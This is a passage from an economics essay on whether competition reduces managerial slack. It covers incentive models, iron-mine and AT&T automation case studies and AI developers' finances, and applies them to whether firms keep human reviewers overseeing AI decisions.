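| Insurers switch firms more readily, and the margin falls to 50 cents | $10 million | 20 million | 5 | $2 million |
| Entry becomes cheaper, and the margin falls to 50 cents | $2.5 million | 5 million | 20 | $0.5 million |

If insurers switch more readily, half the firms leave and the rest double in size. Saving 10 cents a claim is then worth twice as much to a firm's owners, so they have reason to pay its manager a larger bonus for it. If entry becomes cheaper, each firm ends up half its original size, and the same saving is worth half as much. The margin falls equally in both cases, so an analyst who looks only at margins can't tell whether managers' effort will rise or fall.

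Concentration can be even more misleading. When insurers switch more readily, the Herfindahl index rises from 1,000 to 2,000, which would usually suggest that competition has weakened.

Entry doesn't always weaken incentives. Dam and Robinson-Cortés (2019), in *Executive compensation and competitive pressure in the product market*, found that existing firms respond to entry with stronger incentives if they set their output before the newcomers do. They link this to the time firms need to build capacity. A dominant firm whose rivals need years to build plants or data centres may fit their model better than Raith's.

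### What owners can learn from results

Owners who can't watch a manager work have to pay him for results, and the cost depends on how well those results indicate his effort. Suppose hard work raises the chance of a good year at the claims company from 40% to 80%, and the manager would do it for $30,000. A bonus of $75,000 for a good year is enough, because working hard raises his expected bonus by 0.4 × $75,000 = $30,000. The bonus costs the owners an average of 0.8 × $75,000 = $60,000 a year. If a good year brings in an extra $500,000, hard work is worth 0.4 × $500,000 = $200,000 to them, so they offer the bonus.

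Now suppose rivals arrive and the company's results depend heavily on how well those rivals do. Hard work now raises the chance of a good year only from 35% to 50%. The bonus must rise to $200,000, which costs $100,000 a year on average, but hard work is worth only 0.15 × $500,000 = $75,000 to the owners, so they do better to pay no bonus and accept the slack.

Golan, Parlour and Rajan (2015), in *Competition, managerial slack, and corporate governance*, built a model in which competition makes managers' effort harder to infer from results, so firms must pay more to induce it. They give conditions under which more competition leads every firm to switch from high to low effort.

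They also found that a firm's value can rise as slack increases. For example, two equal firms may each get half the market whether both managers work hard or neither does, but if neither does, the owners pay no bonuses. A study that looks only at firms' values could therefore miss a rise in slack. In an earlier version, *Competition, Quality and Managerial Slack*, they noted that tests like those based on takeover laws measure changes in slack, not its level.

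Rivals can also make effort easier to detect. In *Monopoly Slack and Competitive Rigor* (1983), Joseph Farrell imagined a manager choosing between two production methods, each with an even chance of being cheap. If he picks one blindly, he has high costs half the time, but testing one first and switching if it is expensive reduces that to a quarter. A monopoly's owners can't distinguish an unlucky manager from a lazy one, so to get him to test, they must make his pay depend heavily on the outcome, and he wants compensation for the risk. In one of Farrell's examples, his formula implies that they must pay him, on average, 2.13 times what he would accept for choosing blindly.

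If a rival's manager tests the same two methods, the owners can threaten their own manager with a severe penalty for having higher costs than the rival. A manager who tests never incurs this penalty, because he finds the low-cost method whenever there is one. The owners then need to pay him only 1.65 times what they would pay him to choose blindly, which just compensates him for the effort of testing. The comparison works because both managers face the same problem, but Farrell thought it would usually be only a partial remedy.

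Comparing results with a rival's could also make a bonus worthwhile at the claims company. Suppose the two companies tend to have good and bad years together, and the rival's manager works hard. The claims company then has a good year while the rival has a bad one in 15% of years if its own manager also works hard, but in only 7.5% if he doesn't. A $400,000 bonus paid only in those years would give him an average of $30,000 more for working hard, which is what he wants, and would cost the owners an average of $60,000. Since his hard work is worth $75,000 to them, they would pay the bonus.

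In *Designing Managerial Incentives in Competitive Markets*, a working paper about two firms, Ivars (2026) separates what a rival's results show about a manager's effort from what that effort earns the firm. If the two firms' results move together, the cheapest pay scheme rewards the manager for beating the other firm. If they move in opposite directions, it rewards him when both firms succeed, and if they are unrelated, his pay doesn't depend on the rival's results. The structure of the market then determines whether effort is worth paying for. A rival can therefore make effort easier to detect and still leave a firm with more slack.

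Owners may not use the available comparisons, however. Holmstrom and Tirole cite a study of executives' pay which found that firms used such comparisons less than the theory would suggest. Owners have a good reason to limit these comparisons, because an executive whose pay depends only on beating rivals may ignore problems that affect the whole industry.

### Why bonuses are a poor guide to effort

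How managers are paid can change whether competition reduces slack. In *Competition, Contracts, and Innovation*, Metcalf and Simpson (2009) assumed that a manager receives a fixed share of all profit. Suppose a cost-saving project would add $1 million to profit, but the manager would want at least $500,000 for the extra effort. He would then need a half share of all profit. A monopoly already earning $50 million would have to give him $25.5 million to gain $1 million, so its owners would refuse. A firm earning only $200,000 would have $600,000 left after paying him, so its owners would agree.

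Metcalf and Simpson found that competition could encourage cost cutting under a wide range of conditions, even though it made each saving less valuable. Their argument is strongest for firms that reward managers mainly with shares. If the owners can pay a separate bonus for a cost-cutting project, the monopoly's existing profit no longer matters.

The evidence on pay is mixed. Cuñat and Guadalupe found that British manufacturers tied directors' pay more closely to performance after a sharp rise in the pound in 1996 increased foreign competition. Aggarwal and Samwick (1996), in *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation*, found weaker incentives in more competitive American industries. Neither result shows what happened to effort. In the simplified version of Schmidt's model, adding a few rivals lowers the bonus from 0.40 to 0.20 but raises effort from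 0.40 to 0.50, because the fear of closure replaces part of the bonus.

### Working out which model fits

An analyst can't observe effort directly, but can look for the conditions on which the predictions depend.

| What to find out | Slack is more likely to fall if | Slack may persist or grow if |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits when costs fall | The whole industry benefits, and prices follow | Only this firm benefits |
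| What managers gain from more profit | They must reach a target to keep their jobs or their basic pay | They receive a small share of profit and already earn enough |
| What happens to executives' expected pay | It falls as competition grows | Offers from other employers keep it high |
| How close the firm is to closing | It has little cash, and its managers have much to lose | It has large reserves, or its managers could easily find similar jobs |
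| Why competition has increased | Buyers switch more readily, and weaker firms leave | Entry has become cheaper, and each firm sells less |
| What results reveal about effort | Owners compare the firm with rivals doing similar work | Results depend more on luck and on what rivals do |

The answers may conflict. At a large, profitable firm, one condition may matter much more than the rest, so it would be a mistake to give them equal weight.

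 The distance from closure deserves particular attention, because it can reverse the effect of the same new rival.

Suppose the amounts in the simplified case are in millions of dollars, and a new rival lowers the value of a cost cut to the claims company's owners from $800,000 to $600,000. The company was in no danger of closing before the rival arrived. Now, if it has no debt and the manager fails to cut costs, there is a 5% chance that it will close and he will lose $2 million in future pay. K is therefore $100,000, and his effort falls from 0.40 to 0.35. If the company has borrowed so much that the chance of closure is 25%, K is $500,000 and his effort rises from 0.40 to 0.55.

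### From effort to oversight

These models predict how hard managers will work to raise profit, so they apply to human oversight only where oversight is slack. If the claims company's reviewers cost it more than they save, dismissing them is one of the cost cuts a harder-working manager might make. If it is the only cut available, the chance that he makes it in the simplified case is 40% under monopoly, 50% with a few rivals and 37.5% with many. The reviewers' jobs are not necessarily safer with many rivals, though, because the company may not survive.

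If the reviewers save the company more than they cost, a manager who works harder would instead have reason to strengthen oversight, by training the reviewers better or setting up a long-delayed review team for a new AI system.

More competition could lead a manager either to dismiss reviewers who approve every decision unread or to make them read. Dismissing them would add $1 a claim to profit. If careful reading would save the company $1.50 a claim, making them read would be more profitable. If it would save only 50 cents, dismissing them would be more profitable, even if claimants would have gained far more from the reading.

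## Learning from industries where competition suddenly rose

Economists look for industries where competition rose at a known date and for reasons the firms didn't control. They use these cases to learn how fast a sheltered firm changes once rivals arrive and what it cuts first, which models of managers' effort don't predict. The iron mines around the Great Lakes are an unusually well-documented case.

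### A century without foreign rivals

Schmitz (2005), in *What Determines Productivity?*, describes how mines in Minnesota and a few nearby areas supplied the steel mills of the Great Lakes for nearly a century without foreign competition. Ore is heavy and cheap, sometimes only $10 a ton at the mine, so the cost of shipping protected them. A Brazilian producer would send ore to Chicago only if it earned more there, after shipping, than in Europe. The Chicago price could therefore rise as high as

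European price + (shipping to Chicago − shipping to Europe)

before Brazilian ore became a threat. With 1994 figures for pellets, a processed form of ore, this ceiling is $38.03 + ($24.35 − $6.50) = $55.88 a ton, or 47% above the European price.

In the early 1980s the ceiling fell because steel production slumped on both sides of the Atlantic. Between 1982 and 1984, the price Brazilian producers received at their own docks for ore bound for Europe dropped by over 25%. In the 1994 example, a 25% drop would lower the ceiling to $48. In Chicago, Brazilian pellets would have cost over 20% more than local ones in the late 1970s, but over 20% less by the early 1980s. Minnesota's pellet output had already halved between 1980 and 1982, and owners temporarily shut every mine while they considered closing it permanently.

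### Twice the output per hour

Output per hour at the Minnesota pellet mines had changed little during the 1970s. It was no higher in 1982 than in 1980, and 14% higher in 1983. It was 55% above its 1980 level in 1984, 68% above in 1985 and 122% above in 1987. Output per hour roughly doubled across the whole American industry and in Canada.

Mine closures explain very little of the productivity gain. In Minnesota, they never accounted for more than 7% of the gain since 1980, while improvements within mines that stayed open always accounted for at least 73%. New machines don't explain it either, because investment was at a record low relative to output. American steelmakers adopted much more new technology than iron ore mines did in those years, but their output per hour rose less, by 63% between 1980 and 1988 compared with 103% in iron ore. The workforce also didn't become much more skilled.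 In Canada, hours worked fell by 46% between 1981 and 1990, and labour input adjusted for age and education fell by almost as much, 43%.

Schmitz attributes most of the gain to changes in work rules, particularly those for repairs. Before the crisis, machine operators were not allowed to change a fuse, tighten a bolt or help the repair staff they had called. The repair staff were divided into as many as 30 job categories, and each worker could do only the repairs assigned to their category. A welder might have to wait for a pipefitter to do a job the welder could have done.

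These rules required extra staff and kept machines idle. Suppose a mine cuts its staff by 30%, and its machines go from running 60% of the day to 72%. The staff cut alone would raise output per worker by 43%, but the two changes together raise it by 71%. Shorter waits for repair also save fuel, because the furnaces that harden the pellets stay at about 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit while other machines are being fixed. Canadian mines' output per unit of materials rose by nearly 60%.

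Managers at Minntac, the largest Minnesota mine, estimated that they needed two fewer repair workers for every five operators allowed to maintain their own machines. Repair staff's share of all hours worked fell from 50% to 55% before the crisis to about 28% afterwards. Total employment halved while output returned to its earlier level. Repair work therefore fell by roughly three quarters, and other work by about a quarter.

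Human reviewers resemble these repair workers. If an AI system must wait for a person's approval, a firm threatened by competition can save wages and speed up decisions by dismissing the reviewer. But tons per hour don't measure accidents or long-term damage to machines, so the mines may have lost some useful checks too.

### What the mines cut first

Mines cut back on long-term preventive maintenance and on clearing new ground for mining as the crisis began, before they cut repair posts. Schmitz notes that doing less of this work could raise productivity for only a few years, because a mine that survived would have to resume it.

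The work rules took longer to change because the union had to agree. Some miners relaxed them voluntarily once closure looked likely, but Minntac's sweeping new contract dates from February 1987 and gave the company until the end of June to reorganise its crews. So the mines postponed useful work before they could remove most of the waste. A claims company under similar pressure might cancel its reviewers' training, or stop rechecking samples of their decisions, well before it dismissed any reviewers.

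The mines still had slack after years of pressure. In 1993 the National mine was again facing closure, and new owners bought it on condition that its work rules change again. Its productivity rose sharply within about a year.

### Why nobody had done it earlier

Before the crisis, several groups shared the rents from the mines. The union had won good pay and benefits, and towns taxed the ore at about 10% of its value. New local mines didn't threaten this arrangement. When a steel company opened one in the late 1970s, it faced the same taxes and essentially the same union contract. In *Mining Surplus*, Greenwood and Weiss (2013) model the case as a division of the surplus between firms and unions.

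Schmitz gives little weight to the explanation Stigler might have offered, that the miners took part of their share as leisure, because workers who wanted free time had no reason to leave machines idle as well. He describes the result as "money being flushed down the toilet". He suggests that the groups may have disagreed about how to divide the savings, or distrusted each other's promises. A closure threat makes such disputes easier to settle, because everyone could lose their share.

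Experience in other countries suggests that this threat matters. Schmitz and Galdon-Sanchez, in *Competitive Pressure and Labor Productivity*, report that steel production fell by about a third around the Atlantic but very little around the Pacific. Productivity rose steeply in iron-ore industries that faced heavy pressure, such as those in the United States and Canada, but changed little in Australia and Brazil, where the industries faced little or no pressure.

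The Australian mine Robe River was an exception. Its new owners replaced the senior managers and abruptly ended restrictive work practices on 31 July 1986, although the industry was not in crisis. The union and the regional government resisted, and the mine shut down for short periods, but the managers got most of what they wanted within a few months. Over the next five years, production rose by about 75% and output per hour tripled.

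### Whether plants improve or weak ones leave

Few firms face a threat as severe as the iron mines did. Ready-mix concrete is a more ordinary case. Wet concrete hardens in the truck, so plants compete only with others nearby, and American towns differ greatly in how many plants they have. *Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?* (Backus, 2020) studies plants in about 300 local markets, using data from 1982, 1987 and 1992. It measures output in cubic yards, so charging higher prices didn't make a plant look more productive.

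Because efficient plants may deter rivals, Backus used differences in the number of plants that came from local demand, as measured by building permits and road spending. He then separated the effect of changes within plants from that of weak plants closing. His estimates imply that doubling the number of plants in an area raises productivity by about 3% through changes within plants and 0.3% through closures, though the closure effect is too small to distinguish from zero. (Backus gives 4.56% and 0.46%, but his equation uses logarithms, so those figures apply to an area with about 2.7 times as many plants.)

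In a further test that supports this result, Backus found that the most productive plants gained about as much from competition as the least productive. If competition worked only by closing weak plants, it would raise productivity only at the bottom of the range. His data also hint that plants with more rivals specialise more and use more managers, so competition may not always remove people who supervise.

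The concrete study doesn't track a sudden rise in competition at a known date, so it can't show how quickly plants respond. Backus cites historical cases that can, which Holmes and Schmitz surveyed in 2010. In one, rising cement imports in the 1980s led American cement plants to renegotiate their work rules, much as the iron mines did.

Evidence from broader samples is weaker. Nickell's *Competition and Corporate Performance* (1996) finds that, among about 670 British companies, productivity grew significantly faster at those with more competitors or lower rents, but he calls the theoretical reasons to expect this "not overwhelming". Plant closures may also matter more in other industries than in concrete. In British manufacturing between 1980 and 1992, about half the growth in output per worker came from plants opening, closing or changing their market share.

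### When competition discourages investment

Competition can also reduce spending meant to pay off later. *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) studied listed American manufacturers as imports from China grew between 1991 and 2007. It used China's exports to eight other rich countries to separate the growth in China's capacity from changes in American demand. For each percentage point of an industry's American market that Chinese imports gained, its firms spent about 1% less on research and produced about 1.3% fewer patents than they otherwise would have.

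The simplest comparison hid this decline in patenting. Patenting by computer makers had been booming since before Chinese imports surged in their industry, while patenting by chemical firms, which faced few Chinese imports, was stagnant. The decline appeared once Autor and colleagues allowed for these two trends, and also when they used changes in American trade policy to measure the shock.

Patents fell roughly in line with sales and employment, so most firms seem to have shrunk overall rather than cut research in particular. The decline was larger at firms that were already less profitable or had less capital per worker, although only the difference by capital was statistically clear. Some of these weaker firms cut patenting faster than they shrank. An earlier study of European firms found that Chinese competition increased patenting. The results may differ because American industries have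 wider gaps between leaders and laggards, and competition leads firms close to their rivals to innovate but those far behind to give up.

Employing reviewers to prevent lawsuits three years from now is more like funding a research project than keeping an unneeded repair job. When a rival arrives, a strong claims company might keep the reviewers, while a struggling one might cut them even though they would eventually have saved more than they cost.

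### When customers want a weaker check

Some firms sell inspections to customers who want to pass them. Bennett and colleagues reported in 2013 that vehicle-emissions testing stations pass more cars when they have more rivals nearby. A driver whose car fails can go to another station next time, while the pollution harms other people. Becker and Milbourn found something similar in 2011 for credit ratings, which bond issuers usually pay for. As Fitch gained market share, the ratings of the two larger agencies rose and became worse at predicting default.

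Neither result proves causation. Areas with many testing stations may have different cars, and bond markets were changing in other ways while Fitch grew. But both results are consistent with the incentives of the people paying, and in both cases the safeguard mostly benefits people other than those paying for it.

The checks in these cases became less strict. A lenient test may need the same inspector and equipment as a strict one, so leniency might save no money. If insurers dislike having their claims held up, a rival with the same number of reviewers could win business from the claims company by hiring people who rarely object.

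### How fast slack disappears

| Case | What changed | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| North American iron ore (Schmitz) | Brazilian ore became cheaper than local ore in the early 1980s | Looser work rules and fewer repair posts; output per hour doubled | Seven years from 1980, with most of the gain after 1983 |
| Robe River, Australia (Schmitz) | New owners replaced senior managers in 1986 | Restrictive practices ended; output per hour tripled | Months to change the rules, about five years for the full gain |
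| Ready-mix concrete (Backus) | Some areas had more plants than others | About 3% higher productivity with twice as many plants | Unknown, because the study compares areas |
| American manufacturers (Autor and colleagues) | Chinese imports grew from 1991 to 2007 | Less research and about 1.3% fewer patents per point of import growth | Measured over eight-year periods |
| Emissions testing (Bennett and colleagues) | Some stations had more rivals nearby | More cars passed | Unknown, because the study compares stations |
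| Credit ratings (Becker and Milbourn) | A third agency gained market share | Higher ratings that predicted default less well | Gradual, as the agency grew |

The iron mines changed quickly because their survival was in doubt. American carmakers also faced more foreign competition in the early 1980s, but restrictive rules lasted longer in the plants that imports threatened least. Schmitz also notes that American railways barely loosened their rules after deregulation, and takes this as a sign that competition hadn't increased much. That example is weak support, since he infers the level of competition from how little the rules changed.

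It also helped that the mines could save money without buying new equipment. They mostly needed permission to let existing workers do more kinds of work, and the people who could refuse risked losing their own jobs if they did. Once the work rules had begun to loosen, output per hour nearly doubled in the four years after 1983.

Economists are more likely to write about an industry that doubles its productivity than about one where little happens, so the iron mines are a poor guide to the size of a typical response. They may be a better guide to its timing, although many reviewers would have less protection than the miners did. If no contract or law requires the claims company to keep its reviewers, it could dismiss them within weeks of deciding to. Most of the delay would then be the time managers take to believe the company is in danger.

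## Estimating how soon a dominant firm will replace people with machines

A dominant firm may keep people checking an AI system's work because it is slow to install something cheaper, even if nobody there values their oversight. The oversight would then last only as long as the delay, so an analyst needs to know whether market power makes firms slower to adopt labour-saving technology.

### What a cheaper method is worth to a monopolist

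Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist gains less from a new technology than a competitive firm does, because part of the profit it would earn with the technology only replaces profit it already earns. Economists call this the replacement effect. Suppose that in the Cournot example, where demand is P = a − Q and a − c = 100, a machine takes over some work from people and cuts unit cost by 5. A monopolist would sell 52.5 units instead of 50, and its profit would rise by 52.5² − 50², or about 256. Under perfect competition, firms would sell 100 units at a price equal to their cost. If only one of them had the machine, it could charge slightly less than the others, take the whole market and earn about 5 × 100 = 500.

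A saving this small rarely lets a firm take a whole market. If five firms share the market and only one buys the machine, its output rises from 16.7 to 20.8 units and its profit rises by 156 before the cost of the machine. A monopolist gains more because it applies the saving to more units. At a price of 200, the monopolist would buy the machine, but a firm in the five-firm market would not.

The monopolist gains most from buying the machine if doing so keeps a rival out. Suppose a newcomer could enter only with the machine, and the supplier will sell to just one firm. Before fixed costs, the monopolist earns 2,756 if it buys the machine and 1,003 if the newcomer does, so the machine is worth 1,753 to it. The newcomer would pay at most 1,194, which is its earnings of 1,344 minus fixed costs of 150. But if the supplier sells to anyone who pays, buying early may not keep the newcomer out. If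 the newcomer enters with the machine regardless, the monopolist gains only 222 by buying one too.

A monopolist also loses more if the change interrupts its work. Holmes, Levine and Schmitz (2012), in *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions*, point out that firms sometimes have to cut output temporarily when they adopt a new technology. They lose the rent on the missed sales, which is larger when the price is higher. Suppose the claims company would lose 1 million claims during a switchover. At a price of $12 it would lose $3 million in rent, but if rivals had forced the price down to $9.10 it would lose only $100,000. If the new technology saves 10 cents a claim on 10 million claims a year, the company would need three years to recover the larger loss and about five weeks to recover the smaller one.

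With a saving of $1 a claim, however, the company would recover even the $3 million in under four months. Switchover losses therefore delay small improvements much more than large ones. They are also a smaller obstacle to replacing reviewers than to replacing the staff who did the work before the AI system. Installing the system might disrupt the company for months, but once it is running, dismissing the people who check its decisions could speed up the work.

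### Cash machines and supermarket scanners

Since these incentives conflict, economists have studied when firms adopted new machines. Hannan and McDowell (1984), in *The Determinants of Technology Adoption*, found that larger banks, and banks in more concentrated local markets, were more likely to install cash machines at any given time, other things being equal. However, Levin, Levin and Meisel (1987), in *A Dynamic Analysis of the Adoption of a New Technology*, found that firms in less concentrated markets tended to adopt optical scanners in their food stores sooner.

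In both industries, concentration seems to have mattered mainly at the start. The difference between food markets shrank as more firms followed the first adopters. *Behind the Diffusion Curve* reports that concentration sped up the adoption of cash machines only while few banks in a market had them, and that a bank became more likely to install them as more of its rivals did. A dominant firm's market position may therefore be a poor predictor of when it will adopt a technology once its rivals have done so.

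The cash-machine results also reflect more than savings on wages. *Adoption of Technologies With Network Effects* (Saloner and Shepard, 1995) found that banks with more branches adopted the machines earlier, mainly because a cash card is more useful when customers can use it in more places. *The Impact of Technology Adoption on Market Structure* (Hannan and McDowell, 1990) found signs that the machines won customers from competitors. A claims company has no such reason to automate its checking if the insurer can't see whether a person checked a claim.

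The date of first use can also mislead. *Market Structure, Uncertainty, and Intrafirm Diffusion* (Levin, Levin and Meisel, 1992) followed 63 grocery chains in 32 large US cities. Chains with larger market shares installed their first scanners sooner but spread them through their stores more slowly. Suppose a dominant chain starts in year 1 and converts 10% of its stores a year, while a small chain starts in year 3 and converts 25% a year. The small chain overtakes the dominant one about 16 months after it starts and finishes four years earlier. An announcement that a dominant firm has begun to automate its reviews is therefore weak evidence of when the last reviewer will leave.

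### Ninety years of telephone operators

AT&T, which dominated the American telephone industry for most of the twentieth century, is an extreme case of slow automation. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, date the first automatic switching system to 1889, but AT&T didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919 and didn't convert its last manual exchange until 1978. It had a lot to gain from automating, because by the 1920s it was the country's largest employer and operators made up more than half of its workforce. Its engineers expected automatic switching to reduce the need for operators by 70% to 80%.

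Part of the early delay was technical. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who didn't know a number. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name, and they couldn't dial those names until AT&T assigned letters to the numbers on the dial. The company also needed new telephones, directories and accounts, and had to teach its customers to dial.

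Feigenbaum and Gross use a model to show why connections between tasks can stop a firm from automating even one of them. Suppose that an activity costs 70 cents a unit when people do all of it. Automating one central task saves 20 cents but adds 30 because the machine fits badly with the work people still do by hand, so the cost rises to 80 cents. Automating everything would cut the cost to 30 cents, but the firm would have to pay to convert every task. Until the savings justify that expense, a firm that cares only about profit will keep the people.

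After 1919, the size of local markets explains much of the remaining delay. Manual switching became much harder as a city grew, because a network of 1,000 subscribers has about 500,000 possible connections, while one of 10,000 has about 50 million. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some automatic switching, but only 7% of those outside the largest 500 did. The island that kept its operators until 1978 had only about 2,000 people.

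### Telling obstacles from slack

If AT&T would have lost money by automating earlier, its delay wasn't slack. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the delay at least partly to organisational and economic obstacles. They note that regulation limited AT&T's return on capital, which could have weakened its incentive to save money, but that the company could also use the cost of new equipment to justify higher rates.

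They also point out that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its exchanges, and Australia from 1912 to 1991. The delay therefore wasn't peculiar to AT&T, but monopoly could still have contributed to it, because state-owned postal organisations ran the telephones in both countries. Some of AT&T's small independent rivals adopted automatic switching before it, particularly in rural areas where it was hard to staff an exchange around the clock. Much of the evidence on AT&T's reasons for waiting comes from its own records, and a company with slack might also have recorded good reasons to wait.

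Feigenbaum and Gross say they don't know what competition would have done, but they suspect it would have slowed automation by dividing the market. They cite a study by Macher and colleagues in which cement plants that faced more competition were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns, apparently because they sold too little to recover the cost. The iron mines were a clearer case of slack, since they could save money by changing work rules without buying new equipment.

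An analyst can look for similar differences in the claims company. If the company has tested an AI checker and found that it would first have to rebuild its appeals process, an obstacle is keeping the reviewers in place. If it has never run a test and similar firms have made the change cheaply, slack is the more likely reason. The reason affects how long the reviewers will stay, because a new manager can end slack within months but may need years to rebuild a system.

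Obstacles can also protect jobs without protecting oversight. When smaller cities switched to dial telephones, the number of operators fell by nearly half. Those who remained were older on average and handled work such as long-distance and emergency calls. The claims company might keep the reviewers who handle appeals and dismiss those who only check the AI system's routine decisions.

### AI adoption by size and market position

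Large firms have been quicker to adopt AI. Between November 2025 and January 2026, about 18% of American firms used it in at least one business function, and these firms employed 32% of workers. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% used it. But most adopters used AI in three functions or fewer, and adoption has seldom reduced employment. In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, reported by AI News (2026), over 90% of firms saw no measurable effect of AI on their headcount over the previous three years.

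These figures are consistent with large firms spreading fixed costs over more output, but they don't show whether market power matters, because a large firm can have strong rivals. *Competition in the age of AI* (2026), an OECD paper, found no significant link between adopting non-generative AI, which does not produce text or images, and increases in market power. For generative AI, it identifies opportunities for smaller firms as well as advantages for firms that already have strong capabilities. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, warns that datasets on AI can lead to different conclusions because they measure different things, such as inventing AI, using it or impressing investors with it.

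AI's effect on competition may also change over time. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (2026) presents a model in which large firms gain market share first, because using AI involves fixed costs, and smaller firms take some of it back once AI has spread widely. If this is right, reviewers at a dominant firm could be at risk of replacement twice, first when the firm's size makes automation worthwhile and again when smaller rivals catch up.

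AT&T's ninety years are probably a poor guide to how long either would take. The software company described earlier let the share of code changes reviewed by people fall from 89% to 68% in just over a year, and it didn't have to replace its customers' equipment.

### Whether firms automate more than is good for them

A monopolist might also hold back because it would suffer more from the effects of its own layoffs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model an industry of N identical firms whose workers spend part of their wages on the industry's products. When a firm replaces a worker, it saves s, but the industry loses sales worth ℓ because the worker has less to spend. The firm bears only 1/N of that loss. If k measures how quickly automation gets harder, each firm automates a share of its work equal to

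(s − ℓ/N)/k,

while the share that would maximise the firms' combined profit is

(s − ℓ)/k.

The difference is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, which is zero for a monopolist and grows with the number of firms, N. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate this with an example in which an AI system costs 30% of a wage, displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. The table sets k equal to the wage and adds a case in which workers spend only 1% of their income on those products.

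| Number of firms | Work automated if workers spend 50% of income in the industry | Work automated if they spend 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 69.3% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 69.7% |
| 5 | 63% | 69.9% |
| Very many | 70% | 70% |

In the first case, a monopolist automates half as much as firms in a very competitive industry, and adding a single rival closes half of that gap. In the second, market power has almost no effect on how much firms automate. The claims company is much closer to the second case, because its reviewers spend hardly any of their wages on settling insurance claims.

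Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a one-industry model understates the problem, since displaced workers also spend less on everything else. This also makes dominance in one industry a weaker safeguard, because most of the lost sales fall on firms in other industries. The model contains no data on real firms, and the excess automation it predicts lowers profits and wages. Because people and machines produce the same output in its basic version, the model can't show whether human checks prevent harm.

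### Dating the change at one firm

An analyst can start estimating the date by finding the year in which automation would pay for itself. Suppose an AI checker could catch the same errors as the claims company's reviewers, who cost $1 a claim. The checker costs 90 cents a claim now, and its price falls by 30% a year. The company would have to spend $12 million on new systems and wants to recover this within two years, so it must save $6 million a year, or 60 cents on each of its 10 million claims. The checker's price would have to fall to 40 cents, which would take about 2.3 years.

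A rival with 2 million claims and the same $12 million cost would have to save $3 a claim, which is impossible when reviewers cost only $1 a claim. If a supplier offered a ready-made checker with no installation cost, both firms could save 10 cents a claim immediately. So it matters whether the firm and its rivals can rent the replacement or have to build it themselves.

The analyst should then allow for delays after that date. The change could take longer if the firm would lose a lot of output during the switchover and earns a high rent on each unit, if other departments rely on other work the reviewers do, or if regulators, unions or customers have to agree. These factors might add a few months for reviewers who only approve decisions, or several years for those who also run the appeals process.

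She should also ask how much checking the reviewers will still do by then. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite Bastani and Cachon's finding that giving people an incentive to oversee AI well becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. Useful oversight could therefore end before the firm replaces the reviewers.

Finally, it helps to know which decisions a person still checks and on what terms the firm is hiring reviewers. In the months before an exchange switched to dial, AT&T needed temporary operators for jobs that were about to disappear. If the claims company starts replacing departing reviewers with staff on six-month contracts, it may already have chosen a date for automating their work.

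## Applying the test to firms that build and use AI

Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, but they compete hard and some lose a lot of money. The test therefore gives a different result for AI developers than for an established firm that uses AI, such as a large health insurer.

### A concentrated industry with little security

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had revenue of $13 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Its rival Anthropic, which makes Claude, had $4.6 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. OpenAI's share of the two companies' combined revenue was 74%. By the third quarter of 2026 its share had fallen to 37%, with revenue of about $10 billion against Anthropic's $17 billion, according to press reports cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10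 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). A Herfindahl index for these two companies alone would be above 5,000 in both periods. Including Google and other developers would lower it, but even a high index would be weak evidence that the leader's position is secure, because the leader in this industry can change within a year.

Models lose their lead even faster. The research group Epoch AI calculated in 2026 that the median model stays at the front for about seven weeks. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which thezvi considers disappointing and attributes partly to models that compared poorly with OpenAI's. OpenAI also competes on price, and in October it released GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two of its other models. Anthropic buys computing from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and has warned that major cloud providers could favour their own AI products, according to NDTV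 Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

This rivalry may not last. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, argues that AI's economies of scale may increase concentration, since a model is expensive to develop but cheap to offer to one more user. For now, a developer that spends much more than its rivals can't count on its customers to pay the difference.

### Paying for oversight with investors' money

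Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and an operating loss of $693 million, according to IBTimes Australia's *When Is Anthropic's IPO?*. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, so it must have lost about $1.7 billion in the first. In the third quarter it lost $567 million, or about 3% of revenue. Its first-half net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of convertible notes and similar instruments.

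thezvi considers Anthropic profitable, citing the second quarter and its positive operating cash flow. By the affordability test, which also deducts the return investors require, it earns no rent yet. Part of its spending goes on future models, so it could probably show a large profit for a while if it stopped developing them, but rivals would soon overtake it.

OpenAI is further from earning rents. Its operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. In November it raised $11 billion, the first part of a round of up to $20 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд* (2026). The $11 billion covers about one quarter's loss. OpenAI had first sought a higher valuation, according to Playtech's *OpenAI își crește veniturile cu 50%, dar pierde și mai mulți bani* (2026).

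Suppose human oversight costs each developer 5% of revenue, which is a guess. Anthropic would pay $850 million a quarter and OpenAI $500 million. Neither earns enough rent to cover this, but both could use investors' money. At the end of June, Anthropic still had $131.7 billion of the $141.1 billion it had raised. If it spent that money on nothing else, it could pay for oversight at this rate for 39 years.

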